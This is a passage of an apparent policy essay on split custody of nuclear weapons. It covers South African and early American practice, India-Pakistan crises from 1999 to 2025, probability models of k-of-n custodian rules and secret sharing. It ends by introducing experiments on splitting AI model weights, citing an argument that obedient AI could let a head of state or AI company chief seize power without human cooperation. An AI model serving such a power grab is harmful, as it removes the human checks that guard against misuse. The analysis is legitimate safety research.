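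Earlier practice was looser than the Armscor account suggests. Kelley reports that in 1979, when civilian scientists still ran the work, they brought the front and back sections of a device together at least once for an experiment, in an ordinary building far from any high-security vault. That device was later kept for a time in an abandoned coal mine. The accounts do not conflict, because Armscor's vault came afterwards. But they show that dividing a weapon into two halves gives no protection unless people follow a rule about keeping the halves apart.

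If the Armscor official was right, any one of the four code-holders could block the assembly of a weapon. That would have been a strong barrier to an engineer, a thief or a general. It was probably weaker against the head of government, who could replace a minister for refusing and wait for the successor to receive the code. The separation also relied more on locks than on distance, since one company kept both halves of every device in the same building.

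Nobody ever gave an order that would have tested the four. Under the strategy Stumpf describes, South Africa would first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If its territory was threatened, it would privately tell powers such as the United States, and if they did not step in, it might test a bomb underground. South Africa never went beyond the first stage.

De Klerk authorized the dismantling in the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990). Each device had two halves, so officials could have disarmed the country sooner by destroying one half of every device first. De Klerk instead chose to take apart one complete device at a time, so South Africa kept some usable weapons until near the end. The last uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991.

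### Did anyone refuse?

The AEC's leaders often refused to agree to a transfer, as Lilienthal did in June 1948, when Truman sided with him. But the Department of Defense history describes no case of an AEC custodian refusing an order to release a weapon, or of an officer trying to take one without an order. South Africa's code-holders never had to choose whether to release a weapon.

Neither country's experience shows a custodian stopping a misuse, though custodians may have deterred some, because people may not attempt what they expect to fail. The evidence that custody caused delays is firmer, since delays occurred during the American alert of 1955. One recorded benefit is that while the AEC held the capsules, the military had to ask the president for them and justify the number, and Truman and Eisenhower often approved fewer than the Joint Chiefs wanted.

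American leaders gave up separate storage step by step as they placed more weapons near the forces that would use them. South Africa apparently kept its devices in halves until it dismantled them. This was practical because the government planned to reveal a bomb in a crisis and did not need to be able to fire one within minutes.

### Too few and too slow?

Their small size is a weak reason to doubt that these arsenals can tell us much about a modern one. In 1949, when the AEC held all the American weapons, there were 169 of them, close to the outside estimates for Pakistan and for India today. By 1959 the American stockpile was larger than all the world's military stockpiles combined are today. A sceptic could also object that these arsenals were too slow to tell us much about a modern one.

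A better objection is that separated weapons take too long to prepare. Site Baker had two assembly teams of 77 technicians each to prepare its bombs. By early 1960 some allied aircraft in Europe were on 15 minutes' alert with American weapons assigned to them. A missile in a sealed canister or a submarine on patrol is more like those aircraft than the bombs of 1949. Neither country's record shows that a state can keep its weapons in separate hands and still fire them within minutes. The American record suggests that a government that wants such speed will give up the separation.

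Civilian custody weakened because the AEC relied on the military's guards and communications, accepted an emergency rule that the military could trigger, and let officers do its custodians' work, not because the bombs were slow to assemble. The AEC officially kept custody of the high-yield weapons at the bases until February 1959, two years after officers had replaced its civilians there. A state with modern weapons could make the same arrangements and still report that a separate body had custody.

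## What happened to separated weapons in crises

India and Pakistan have gone through six military crises since their nuclear tests of 1998. In the worst of them, both governments had reason to bring warheads and delivery systems together in case of war. If leaders do that as soon as a crisis begins, separation restrains people only in peacetime, when they have the least reason to misuse a weapon.

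Most of the public evidence from these crises concerns threats, missile tests and meetings. A government can do all of these without moving any warheads out of their depots, so this evidence does not show what the custodians did.

### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the town of Kargil. By early July they were losing, and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington to ask President Clinton for help.

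Bruce Riedel, who handled South Asia on Clinton's National Security Council staff, later wrote of "disturbing information" that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal. By his account, which Dawn reported in May 2002, the army did this without Sharif's knowledge. In 2015, according to NDTV's *Pakistan was preparing to deploy nuclear weapons against India during Kargil war*, Riedel said the CIA's top-secret briefing on 4 July, the day Clinton met Sharif, had described preparations "for deployment and possible use". He called the intelligence "very compelling".

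Other accounts differ on how far the preparations had gone. In *Back from nuclear brink* (Khaleej Times), an American participant recalled learning on the eve of Sharif's arrival that Pakistan "might be preparing its nuclear forces for deployment", and then, overnight, getting more disturbing reports that it was readying its arsenal. *The nuclear confrontation in South Asia* (Ramana and Mian, 2003) says Clinton told Sharif that the army had mobilized "nuclear-tipped missiles", which would mean the warheads were already mated. The difference matters because an army can fuel missiles and drive launchers out of their garages while the warheads stay locked up.

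None of these accounts describes what American intelligence saw. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood suggests that it may have seen satellite images of activity at a missile test range and at Sargodha air base (Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*). Such images could have shown launchers and aircraft, but not whether anyone had fitted a warhead.

Pervez Musharraf, then the army chief, denied having moved nuclear assets, and so did India. Kerr and Nikitin report that Musharraf later claimed Pakistan's nuclear capability "was not yet operational" in 1999. But he had planned the Kargil operation and had good reason to deny that it had raised a nuclear danger. Some Pakistani newspapers reported that the Americans had faked the threat to make Sharif withdraw. Riedel replied that the worry was genuine, according to Dawn, though he had advised Clinton to raise the intelligence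 only when Sharif was without his aides. The Americans therefore used the intelligence as leverage, but it could still have been accurate.

Sharif reportedly seemed "taken aback" when Clinton told him of the preparations, but he would have been just as surprised if they had never happened. If Riedel was right, the army could start to undo the separation without the consent of the elected head of government. Pakistan had not yet set up the National Command Authority, so no formal body existed to stop the army.

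The journalist Raj Chengappa reported that India raised its delivery systems to "Readiness State 3", in which some bombs would be "ready to be mated with their delivery vehicles at short notice". Ramana and Mian consider this the most credible report of Indian preparations. The wording suggests that scientists had completed some bombs, or were about to, but that nobody had fitted them to aircraft or missiles. If so, BARC would have released some of its cores.

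The only source for this is one journalist with good defence contacts. It also does not fit easily with what Kampani's interviewees recalled, which is that until Kargil the air force did not know what types of nuclear weapon India had. Both could be true if the scientists told the air force during the crisis, in which case crews would have been preparing to receive weapons they had only just heard about.

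### The mobilization of 2001 and 2002

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Musharraf, by then Pakistan's ruler, reportedly ordered the arsenal moved to "at least six secret new locations". Kerr and Nikitin explain that Pakistan's leaders were unsure whether the United States would strike their nuclear weapons if they refused to help it against the Taliban. This is the most specific report of Pakistan moving its weapons in any of these episodes, and it does not involve assembling them. The order was apparently meant to protect the weapons rather than prepare them for use.

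In December 2001, gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and sent its army to the border, and Pakistan sent its army too. Estimates of the number of soldiers facing each other range from half a million to nearly a million. The danger of war rose again in May 2002, after gunmen killed more than 30 people, including soldiers' families, at Kaluchak in Indian-administered Kashmir. Ramana and Mian report that India had plans to attack on 15 June, which its army chief later confirmed.

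Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, describe public talk at that time of unusual movement around Pakistan's nuclear sites, and unconfirmed reports that some missiles had moved. Kerr and Nikitin write that there were no reports of Pakistan mating warheads, even at the highest alert levels of 2001 and 2002. The lack of reports is some evidence that Pakistan mated none, because the standoff lasted about ten months and the United States, which was fighting in neighboring Afghanistan with Pakistani help, had good reason to watch. But the SPD could have put cores into warheads, or moved warheads closer to their missiles, without mating any of them.

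Pakistan's air force also practised landing on the motorway between Islamabad and Lahore, perhaps because it feared Indian strikes on its bases. Separated storage makes this precaution harder to use, because an aircraft on a road is further from its bombs. The government must either leave the aircraft without its bombs or move them by road too.

### Balakot, 2019

On 26 February 2019, twelve days after a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian paramilitary troops, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in Pakistan. The aircraft were Mirage 2000s, the type that DRDO had once modified to carry India's first deliverable bomb. Yusuf and Zeb point out that Pakistan already believed these aircraft could have a nuclear role, and that its leaders could have taken the raid for an attempt at pre-emption. The leaders decided to wait for daylight to find out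 what India had done.

The next day Pakistani aircraft struck back, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. Pakistan's NCA also met, and the country's military spokesman said, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means."

Each government then accused the other of preparing nuclear weapons. According to Sood, Indian officials told the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told the US national security adviser, John Bolton, that India had moved first to deploy its weapons. Pompeo later wrote that American diplomats needed "a few hours" to convince each side that nobody was preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects this account is somewhat exaggerated.

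The evidence for missile movements is better. Indian media reported that India had deployed missiles and chosen six targets. India publicly denied the deployment at the time, but Ajay Bisaria, then its high commissioner in Islamabad, later spoke of nine missiles. The missiles could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani decision-makers saw no real threat that India would fit them with nuclear warheads.

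If so, separated storage may have helped calm the crisis, because Pakistan could treat a missile near the border as a conventional threat. But this is hard to reconcile with what the army chief reportedly told Bolton. Either Pakistani leaders were more worried than Yusuf and Zeb suggest, or they exaggerated the danger to get Washington involved. Yusuf advised Pakistan's prime minister on national security between 2019 and 2022, so he may have inside knowledge, but he also has a reason to present his country's leaders as calm.

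### May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India attacked nine sites it described as terrorist bases, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. By 10 May it was striking military airfields across Pakistan. Kristensen and Korda write that Indian conventional weapons hit air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions.

Kristensen and colleagues traced some of the damage through contracts that Pakistan advertised for repairs. The bases listed include Masroor and the Sargodha complex, in and around the Kirana Hills. Tunnels there may be used to handle weapons and missiles. Local people filmed what looked like at least one explosion in the hills, though it did not seem to cause damage. An Indian air marshal denied that the air force had targeted the site or knew what was there. Sood notes that American observers and Pakistani sources reject the claim that India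 struck bases holding nuclear assets.

If there were warheads in the suspected store five kilometres from Masroor, India could hit the base without hitting them. This is a benefit of separation, though it has nothing to do with authorization. The drawback is that an enemy can disable the aircraft or the runway and leave the SPD guarding bombs that nobody can deliver.

On 10 May Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif reportedly called a meeting of the NCA. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told Pakistani television that people should treat it as "a very distant possibility", and then said no meeting had taken place. Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif called the meeting and then cancelled it, which would explain both reports. According to Sood, news that Pakistan was scheduling the meeting helped draw Washington into the crisis. The United States had also picked up what Yusuf and Zeb call "alarming intelligence",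 but nobody has made its content public. It may have concerned warheads or only the next round of air strikes.

Kristensen and Korda judge that India and Pakistan both took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional. For example, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks, Pakistan did not fire its Babur cruise missile because using a dual-capable weapon might have signalled nuclear escalation. If that was the reason, Pakistan did not trust India to assume that Pakistan's nuclear warheads were still in storage.

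### Signals and movements

The table separates what leaders showed the world from what anyone has reported about the weapons themselves.

| Crisis | Signals | Reported preparations or movements | Denials and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistan's foreign secretary threatened to use "any weapon in our arsenal"; a spokesman then denied that this meant nuclear weapons | Pakistani forces preparing; Indian bombs nearly ready to mate | Musharraf and India denied moving nuclear assets |
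| 2001–2002 | Kidwai listed conditions for nuclear use; Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days | Pakistani arsenal moved to new sites in 2001; missile movements in 2002 | Missile reports unconfirmed; no reports of mating |
| 2019 | NCA meeting and the spokesman's remark | Indian missiles deployed; each side accused the other of nuclear preparations | India denied deploying missiles; Pompeo said neither side was preparing for nuclear war |
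| 2025 | Reported call for an NCA meeting | None made public | Defence minister denied that the NCA met; American intelligence still secret |

Signals appear in every crisis, but the only specific claims that anyone was preparing warheads for use come from 1999. Perhaps both countries became more careful after Kargil. The relevant American officials may also not yet have given their accounts of later crises, since Riedel's essay came out three years after Kargil.

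### The danger on the road

The parts of a separated weapon have to travel before anyone can use it, and they are harder to protect on a road than in a bunker.

The most obvious danger is theft. Kerr and Nikitin warn that a core may be easier to steal from an unassembled weapon, and that dispersing the parts gives thieves and disloyal insiders more places to try. In 2016 Rose Gottemoeller, an American official, told a Senate committee that battlefield nuclear weapons "cannot be made as secure" once an army deploys them.

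*The Ally From Hell*, a 2011 Atlantic article by Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder, reported that Pakistan sometimes moved nuclear components through normal traffic in ordinary-looking vans with little visible protection. An American intelligence official quoted in the article claimed that some vans carried assembled weapons. Pakistan's foreign ministry dismissed the article as fiction, and Kristensen and colleagues note that Pakistani officials have repeatedly denied that their nuclear security is deficient.

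The claim about the vans rests largely on unnamed officials, and the government that denied it was unlikely to confirm it even if it was true. But using vans makes some sense, because heavily guarded convoys attract attention and an unmarked van is harder for a satellite to pick out. Pakistan had reason to hide its weapons from the United States as well as India, and the same article reported that the Pentagon had plans to deal with a loss of control over them. The drawback is that a small armed gang could stop a van.

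An enemy could also destroy parts in transit, deliberately or by accident. If Pakistan had been moving a warhead to a nuclear-capable aircraft in 2025, the destination might have been an airfield that India was about to bomb. Moving warheads by air is also risky. In March 2002 a senior Indian air force officer strayed across the Line of Control in a transport plane, and a Pakistani missile damaged the plane during its 11 minutes in Pakistani airspace. Nothing suggests that it carried anything nuclear, but a state moving warheads in a hurry would use similar aircraft.

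A government may also look as if it is about to attack when it moves weapons to protect them, and its enemy may then ready its own. The same problem comes up in general proposals to take weapons off alert. Dual-capable missiles make the mistake easier because a state under attack may be unable to tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear, as Kristensen and Korda point out.

Leaders can also order weapons moved because of a false warning. During the attacks on Mumbai in November 2008, a jailed al-Qaeda member telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Zardari believed him, and the military took extra measures to prepare for an attack. The US secretary of state had to establish that the call was a hoax. There is no evidence that these measures involved nuclear weapons. If they had, a custodian's check that the order was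 genuine would not have helped, because the order would have come from the president.

### Restraint, or a lack of evidence?

Yusuf and Zeb interpret this history more hopefully. They argue that because neither country keeps its arsenal actively deployed, each must take several preparatory steps before it can credibly threaten to use it. They find "no public evidence" that Pakistan began those steps in any of the five crises they studied, which date from 2001–2002 to 2025 and exclude Kargil. If they are right, separation gave leaders time to look for a way out and a visible step they could choose not to take. In 2019, the Americans had the few hours they needed to calm both sides.

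This is plausible, especially for 2002, when no credible report of a mated warhead emerged during ten months of tension. But the public evidence would look much the same if the SPD had sent a few warheads to air bases in May 2002 or May 2025 and quietly taken them back. The custodians and foreign intelligence agencies would know, but the custodians have not spoken and the agencies rarely publish. In The News' *Dangerous myth of the nuclear bluff* (2026), a Pakistani critic objects to a related habit of dismissing past nuclear signals as noise and concluding that people have overstated the risk of escalation.

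Assembly is also an unreliable warning, because the enemy has to see it and a government that fears a strike will try to hide it. In 1999 the Americans reacted to the reported Pakistani preparations, but India, which Sood thinks was the intended audience, did not.

Even if every warhead stayed in its depot, separation may not be the reason they stayed there. Joeck (2008), in *The Indo-Pakistani Nuclear Confrontation*, credits the United States with an important role in preventing escalation in 1999 and 2002. Both crises also stopped well short of the conditions for using nuclear weapons that Kidwai described to his Italian visitors in 2002, which included India seizing a large part of Pakistan's territory or destroying a large part of its army or air force. Pakistan's leaders have therefore never faced the situation that would give them the strongest reason to assemble their weapons.

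Outsiders cannot tell from present evidence whether separation held throughout these crises. Nobody has produced good evidence that either country mated a warhead to a delivery system, but reports from 1999 suggest that both may have taken some of the steps toward doing so.

The most useful record for 1999 would be the CIA briefing of 4 July, with the images or intercepts behind it, because it would show whether the Americans had seen warheads leave a depot or only launchers leave a garage. BARC's records would show whether any cores went out that summer. For the later crises, the SPD's storage logs would show whether its guards released anything, and minutes of leaders' meetings would show why or why not. If the minutes showed that leaders considered assembling weapons and refused, and the logs showed no releases, that would support Yusuf and Zeb. If the logs showed releases followed by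 returns, separation would have lapsed without the public knowing. If nobody released anything because nobody had suggested it, these crises would not have tested the arrangement.

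## Theory: misuse, failure to act and collusion among custodians

There is no recorded case, in the opened archives or the crises in South Asia, of a custodian stopping a misuse, so any estimate of how well split custody prevents misuse has to rest partly on theory. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how the odds of a wrongful release change when a government adds a custodian, relaxes a rule or puts everyone under the same commander, even though nobody knows how likely a real custodian is to release a warhead wrongly.

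### Three custodians

The numbers in this example are invented. Three custodians each hold an item that helps authorize the use of a weapon. In a crisis, each has a 0.01 probability of wrongly releasing their item, through disloyalty, deception or error, and a 0.05 probability of being unreachable when a genuine order goes out. The custodians act independently of one another.

Suppose use requires all three custodians. Misuse then takes three wrongful releases, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But one missing custodian blocks a genuine order. The chance of reaching all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so the arrangement fails to act about 14.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a single custodian.

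Now suppose that any two of the three are enough. A misuse happens if exactly two custodians release wrongly or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The arrangement fails to act if at least two are unreachable:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems and splitting control of AI are both threshold schemes, or k-of-n rules, in which any k of n custodians can act and fewer cannot. Moving from three-of-three to two-of-three illustrates the always/never dilemma, because it makes misuse about 300 times more likely and failure to act about 20 times less likely.

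Which rule is better depends on how bad a misuse would be compared with a failure to act, and on how often a genuine order is likely to come. If a genuine order came in every crisis, a government should require all three custodians only if it thought a misuse more than about 450 times as bad as a failure to act. If a genuine order came in one crisis out of a hundred, the threshold would be only about five times. The rarity of genuine orders is therefore a good argument for strict rules.

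### Superiors and collusion

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the custodians acting independently. If there is also a 0.5% chance that a superior wrongly orders all three to release what they hold and they obey, the chance of misuse rises from one in a million to slightly more than one in 200.

The independence of custodians matters more than their number. If ten custodians under the same superior all had to agree, the chance of misuse would still be 0.5%, and the chance of failing to act would rise to about 40%. With two custodians who had no superior in common, the chance of misuse would be 0.01% and the chance of failing to act 9.8%.

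If the rule requires all three custodians, moving one of them out of the superior's reach also lowers the chance of misuse to about 0.005%. A wrongful order from the superior then succeeds only if the independent custodian goes wrong too. If any two are enough, the superior can use the two who still obey, and the chance of misuse stays above 0.5%.

Pakistan's warhead guards and missile units have had a shared superior of this kind, and a head of government usually has authority over all of a country's custodians. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* recommends requiring an additional senior official to authorize any American launch, so that the top of the chain of command would need two people's consent instead of one.

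Custodians can also collude without an order from above. Suppose three custodians have no superior, but one who has decided to release wrongly has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each of the others. The chance that all three release wrongly is then about one in 3,000, several hundred times higher than if each decided independently.

*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) describes a breakdown of this kind. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, allegiances at the top of the Soviet state suddenly shifted, and for three days the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch nuclear weapons. The paper adds that the Russian military still had physical control of the launch codes in 1997, so a president's formal part in the decision might not have stopped the military from launching.

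The textbook *Cryptography* cites a 1992 report in Time magazine that any two of the president, the defence minister and the defence ministry could together control Russia's weapons. Arceneaux's later account describes a stricter rule, in which three officials must act jointly. If Time was right, the safeguard was weak, because a minister who controlled the ministry could have controlled the weapons without the president.

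### One weapon and many

The parts of a single weapon form an all-of-n arrangement. If three custodians separately hold the core, the rest of the warhead and the missile, all three have to contribute, and no rule can let two of them complete the weapon without the third. A government that divides a weapon this way gets strong protection against misuse and a high risk of failing to act, whether or not it wants that balance.

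Having many weapons changes this only if different people hold the parts for different weapons. If one laboratory keeps every core, as BARC reportedly did in India, a hundred weapons need the same consents as one. Spare parts help if an enemy destroys some of them, but the laboratory can still block use of the whole arsenal by refusing or by being out of contact.

A government could instead give each weapon its own three custodians. With two such sets of custodians, it fails to act only if both sets fail, which happens about 2% of the time. The chance that somebody misuses at least one weapon doubles, but only to two in a million. With a hundred sets, that chance rises to about one in 10,000, because any of the hundred could misuse its weapon.

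Interchangeable parts would give the government more ways to complete a weapon. Suppose two custodians hold each kind of part, and any core fits any assembly and any missile. The government then needs only one custodian of each kind of part to act. The table compares this arrangement with the others, and its last column adds the risk that the superior wrongly commands all the custodians.

| Arrangement | Misuse | Failure to act | Misuse with a shared superior |
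|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% | 3.5% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.53% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| Two complete sets, six custodians | 0.0002% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Two holders of each interchangeable part, six custodians | 0.0008% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Six independent custodians with interchangeable parts fail to act about as rarely as custodians under the two-of-three rule, and they allow far less misuse. But finding six really independent organizations is much harder than finding six depots. If the custodians share a superior, the last four arrangements are almost equally exposed to misuse and differ mainly in how often they fail to act.

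### Sharing a secret

A code is easier to divide than a weapon, because a government can choose how many holders have to cooperate. The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

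Shamir's solution, called secret sharing, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose that the secret is 11 and that any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random multiplier, here 5, and uses the formula f(x) = 11 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that numbers start again from 0 after 16, like the hours on a clock. Each custodian gets one value:

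- The first gets f(1) = 16.
- The second gets f(2) = 21, which becomes 4.
- The third gets f(3) = 26, which becomes 9.

The first and third custodians can now recover the secret. From x = 1 to x = 3, the value changes from 16 to 9, a difference of −7, or 10 modulo 17. That is two steps, so each step adds 5. Subtracting one step from f(1) gives the secret, f(0) = 16 − 5 = 11.

The first custodian's share shows only that the secret and the multiplier add up to 16, modulo 17. They could be 11 and 5, but also 3 and 13, or 0 and 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one multiplier, and the multiplier was random, so all 17 remain equally likely and no amount of computing power would narrow them down. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and those that need three or more custodians use a curve instead of a line.

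Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, saw such schemes as a generalization of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) also described a way to deal with holders who are likely to side with each other. A treaty might require two members of a Russian team and two of an American team to agree before anyone could act, so four Russians would not be enough. In the earlier example, such a rule would stop the superior from relying on two obedient custodians and ignoring the independent one.

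A thief who steals one share of a secret learns nothing about the secret, but one who steals a fissile core has the part of a bomb that is hardest to replace. The theft of a core is easier to detect, because it leaves an empty container that an inspector can find, whereas someone can copy a share without its holder noticing. Shamir's method partly addresses copying, because the custodians can periodically receive new shares of the same secret that do not work with the old ones.

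Recombining a split secret is also harder to undo than reassembling a weapon, because custodians can take a weapon apart again after a crisis but cannot make a person forget a code. In one of Shamir's examples, executives insert cards into a device that makes a temporary copy of the key to sign a company's cheques, and they have to trust the device to destroy that copy afterwards.

### Do more guards help?

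The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, experts had urged the US Congress to add more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains Sagan's reasons using an aircraft as an example. An extra engine helps if another one stops, but it can also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may also become less alert because they expect their colleagues to deal with any trouble. Sagan's third reason was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because the extra protection makes them feel safe.

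The danger from a disloyal newcomer depends on what that person can do alone. If any guard can open the vault, each new guard makes misuse more likely, as in the any-one-of-three row of the table. If everyone has to agree, one disloyal newcomer cannot release anything, but adding custodians can still make a wrongful release more likely if they rely on each other to catch mistakes. Suppose that three custodians check orders carelessly for this reason, and each one's chance of wrongly agreeing to a release rises from 1% to 10%. The chance that all three go wrong is then 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% chance for two careful custodians.

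In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, agreed that guards affect one another's performance but doubted that this usually outweighs the benefit of having more of them. He pointed out that a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty should make little difference. Guards who expect to lose may also run away, so reinforcements could make each of them more effective.

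Bunn also showed how much Sagan's figures depended on his assumption about how quickly guards' effectiveness falls as their number grows. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard was 75% effective and each additional guard took 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six was useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The force then reached a much higher peak effectiveness than Sagan's and never collapsed. Neither had data on the real rate of decline, though Bunn suggested collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers test a site's defences.

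Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported Sagan's claims about infiltrators and shirking, but did not support overcompensation as a cause of failure by itself. In the simulation, managers hired more guards than they could supervise, and security rose for a while and then fell. Ghaffarzadegan built the model mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that the argument is coherent but does not measure how often the problem occurs.

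Sagan and Bunn's later *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This is a good reason to treat guards as possible thieves, but it does not show whether sites with more guards have more thefts. Bunn's reply is stronger than Sagan's argument on the number of guards, provided that the new guards are properly vetted and none can act alone. Sagan's argument is most useful as a warning against counting people or locks without asking what could make them all fail together.

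### Strategic escrow

In the 1990s several American specialists wanted the United States and Russia to store warheads far from their missiles, mainly because they worried about hasty launches. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket off Norway that was studying the northern lights. They took about eight minutes to decide that it was not a threat, which left a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack.

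Blair and colleagues proposed de-alerting, which means making weapons take longer to launch. Some of their measures, such as pinning open the switches that let a missile's engines ignite, left the warheads on the missiles. Their ultimate goal was to separate most or all warheads from their missiles.

Stansfield Turner, an admiral and former CIA director, called his version "strategic escrow". In *A New Nuclear Triad*, Turner (1998) proposed that each country store its warheads some distance from their launchers and invite the other to station observers at the storage sites. In The Christian Science Monitor's *One Way to Summit Success*, he suggested starting with 1,000 American warheads, perhaps 200 miles from their missiles. The president could order this without a treaty. Turner expected that making the weapons ready again would take three or four days, giving diplomats time to work.

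In ordinary escrow, a third party holds something and releases it only when certain conditions are met. Turner's observers would have less power than such a custodian. They could count the warheads going in and out and raise an alarm, but they could not stop the owner from taking them. Simmons's example of Russian and American teams shows how a treaty could give both sides a veto, but a government would be unlikely to let its main rival block its retaliation.

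Blair later set out more detailed options in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*. One would put the warheads for 225 American missiles in empty silos next to the missiles' own. Returning them to the missiles would take days to weeks. A later stage would move the warheads to depots, from which restoring most of the arsenal would take weeks or months. Storing warheads in an adjacent silo adds delay but doesn't necessarily add a second organization that has to consent.

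### The race to re-arm

The main objection to separate storage is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two rivals keep all their warheads in a few depots. The first to make a handful of weapons ready could destroy the other's depots and perhaps win the war. Each would therefore want to start readying its weapons early, and might attack if it saw the other doing so.

Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, expected the United States and Russia to compete in restoring their weapons quickly and to cut corners on safety as they did so. A more cautious government might hesitate to re-arm for fear of provoking its rival, and so leave its depots exposed. They also doubted that observers could help, because in a crisis the host country would probably see them as "enemy agents" and restrict their access.

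The economist Thomas Schelling, known for his work on nuclear deterrence, pointed out in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that an enemy could disable a separated weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of transport between them. An all-of-n arrangement fails if any one part fails, and here an enemy could cause that failure deliberately. Inspections would make the weapons more vulnerable by revealing where the warheads are.

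Blair answered that American and Russian forces were already prone to "break-neck re-alerting" in a crisis, and that a better design could reduce the danger. The adjacent silos would do this by keeping the warheads spread out and protected. But he agreed that depots would be tempting targets. Before anyone relied on them, he wanted, among other conditions, an exact count of stored warheads, the participation of other nuclear states, and agreed rules for re-arming.

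Turner thought the danger of a surprise attack was exaggerated, because even a small surviving force could do unacceptable damage in return. This argument is strong if some of the weapons are out of the enemy's reach. The 1997 proposal by Blair and colleagues would have met that condition by keeping almost 600 US warheads on submarines at sea. Under Turner's final goal of having no ready warheads anywhere, the United States could count on retaliating only if its depots could survive an attack.

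*De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas 2001), a Sandia study, took both sides of the debate seriously. Karas compared the two countries to gunslingers who leave their guns with the barkeeper. They can still collect the guns and fight, but they have time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. Karas argued that both countries should need about the same time to re-arm, to avoid a race to do so, and that any plan for standing weapons down should include a plan for bringing them back. Karas found no measure that convincingly met all the study's criteria, which also included cost and verification.

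This objection applies more strongly to Pakistan and India than it did to the United States. Neither is known to have hundreds of warheads hidden at sea, so each has to protect its weapons on land partly by keeping their locations secret. Foreign observers at the depots would remove that secrecy. The two countries are also neighbours, and whichever could re-arm a day sooner might have a real advantage.

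### If the leaders are killed

Separated storage also requires the leader, or a successor whom the custodians recognize, to stay alive and in contact long enough to give the order. If assembly takes three or four days, that is much longer than the few minutes needed by a leader who plans to launch on warning.

In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a first strike kills everyone entitled to give the order before they can give it. The chance of failing to act is then at least 10%, however many custodians survive. It would be 10.7% if any two of the three custodians were enough and 22.8% if all three had to act.

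A second authority in another city would make it less likely that an attack leaves no one able to order a release. If each authority had an independent 10% chance of being killed, the chance of losing both would be 1%. But if each also had a 0.5% chance of wrongly ordering a release, the chance of misuse would double to about 1%. Governments can reduce that added risk by letting the second authority act only when the first is gone. Simmons imagined a president giving the Joint Chiefs of Staff such an authority, which would take effect if two of them agreed.

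The custodians need a way to tell whether the president is dead or the telephone line is broken. If silence from the capital is enough to pass authority to the deputies, a plotter can create the conditions for a launch by cutting the line. But if the custodians require proof of death, they may fail to act because nobody is left to send it.

Simmons suggested distributing shares in peacetime that would remain useless, even if all the custodians colluded, until the leadership sent one more piece of information. This final message would be short enough to send in the first hours of a war, but somebody would have to survive to send it. Bailey and Barish raised the same difficulty about keeping launch codes off submarines, since the radio frequencies that reach a submerged vessel carry data slowly and an attack might damage the transmitters.

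Karas concluded that the more confident a government is that its command system would survive a first strike, the less it needs to be able to launch quickly and the more acceptable de-alerting becomes. This is a problem for the poorer nuclear states that Narang describes. They lack such a system, so they are the least likely to be able to reassemble their weapons after an attack on the capital.

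## Experiments on splitting an AI model's weights

Carrying out a nuclear order takes guards, drivers, technicians and crews, any of whom may refuse. An AI system that does whatever its controller asks could replace many such people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company might then seize power with a small group, or alone.

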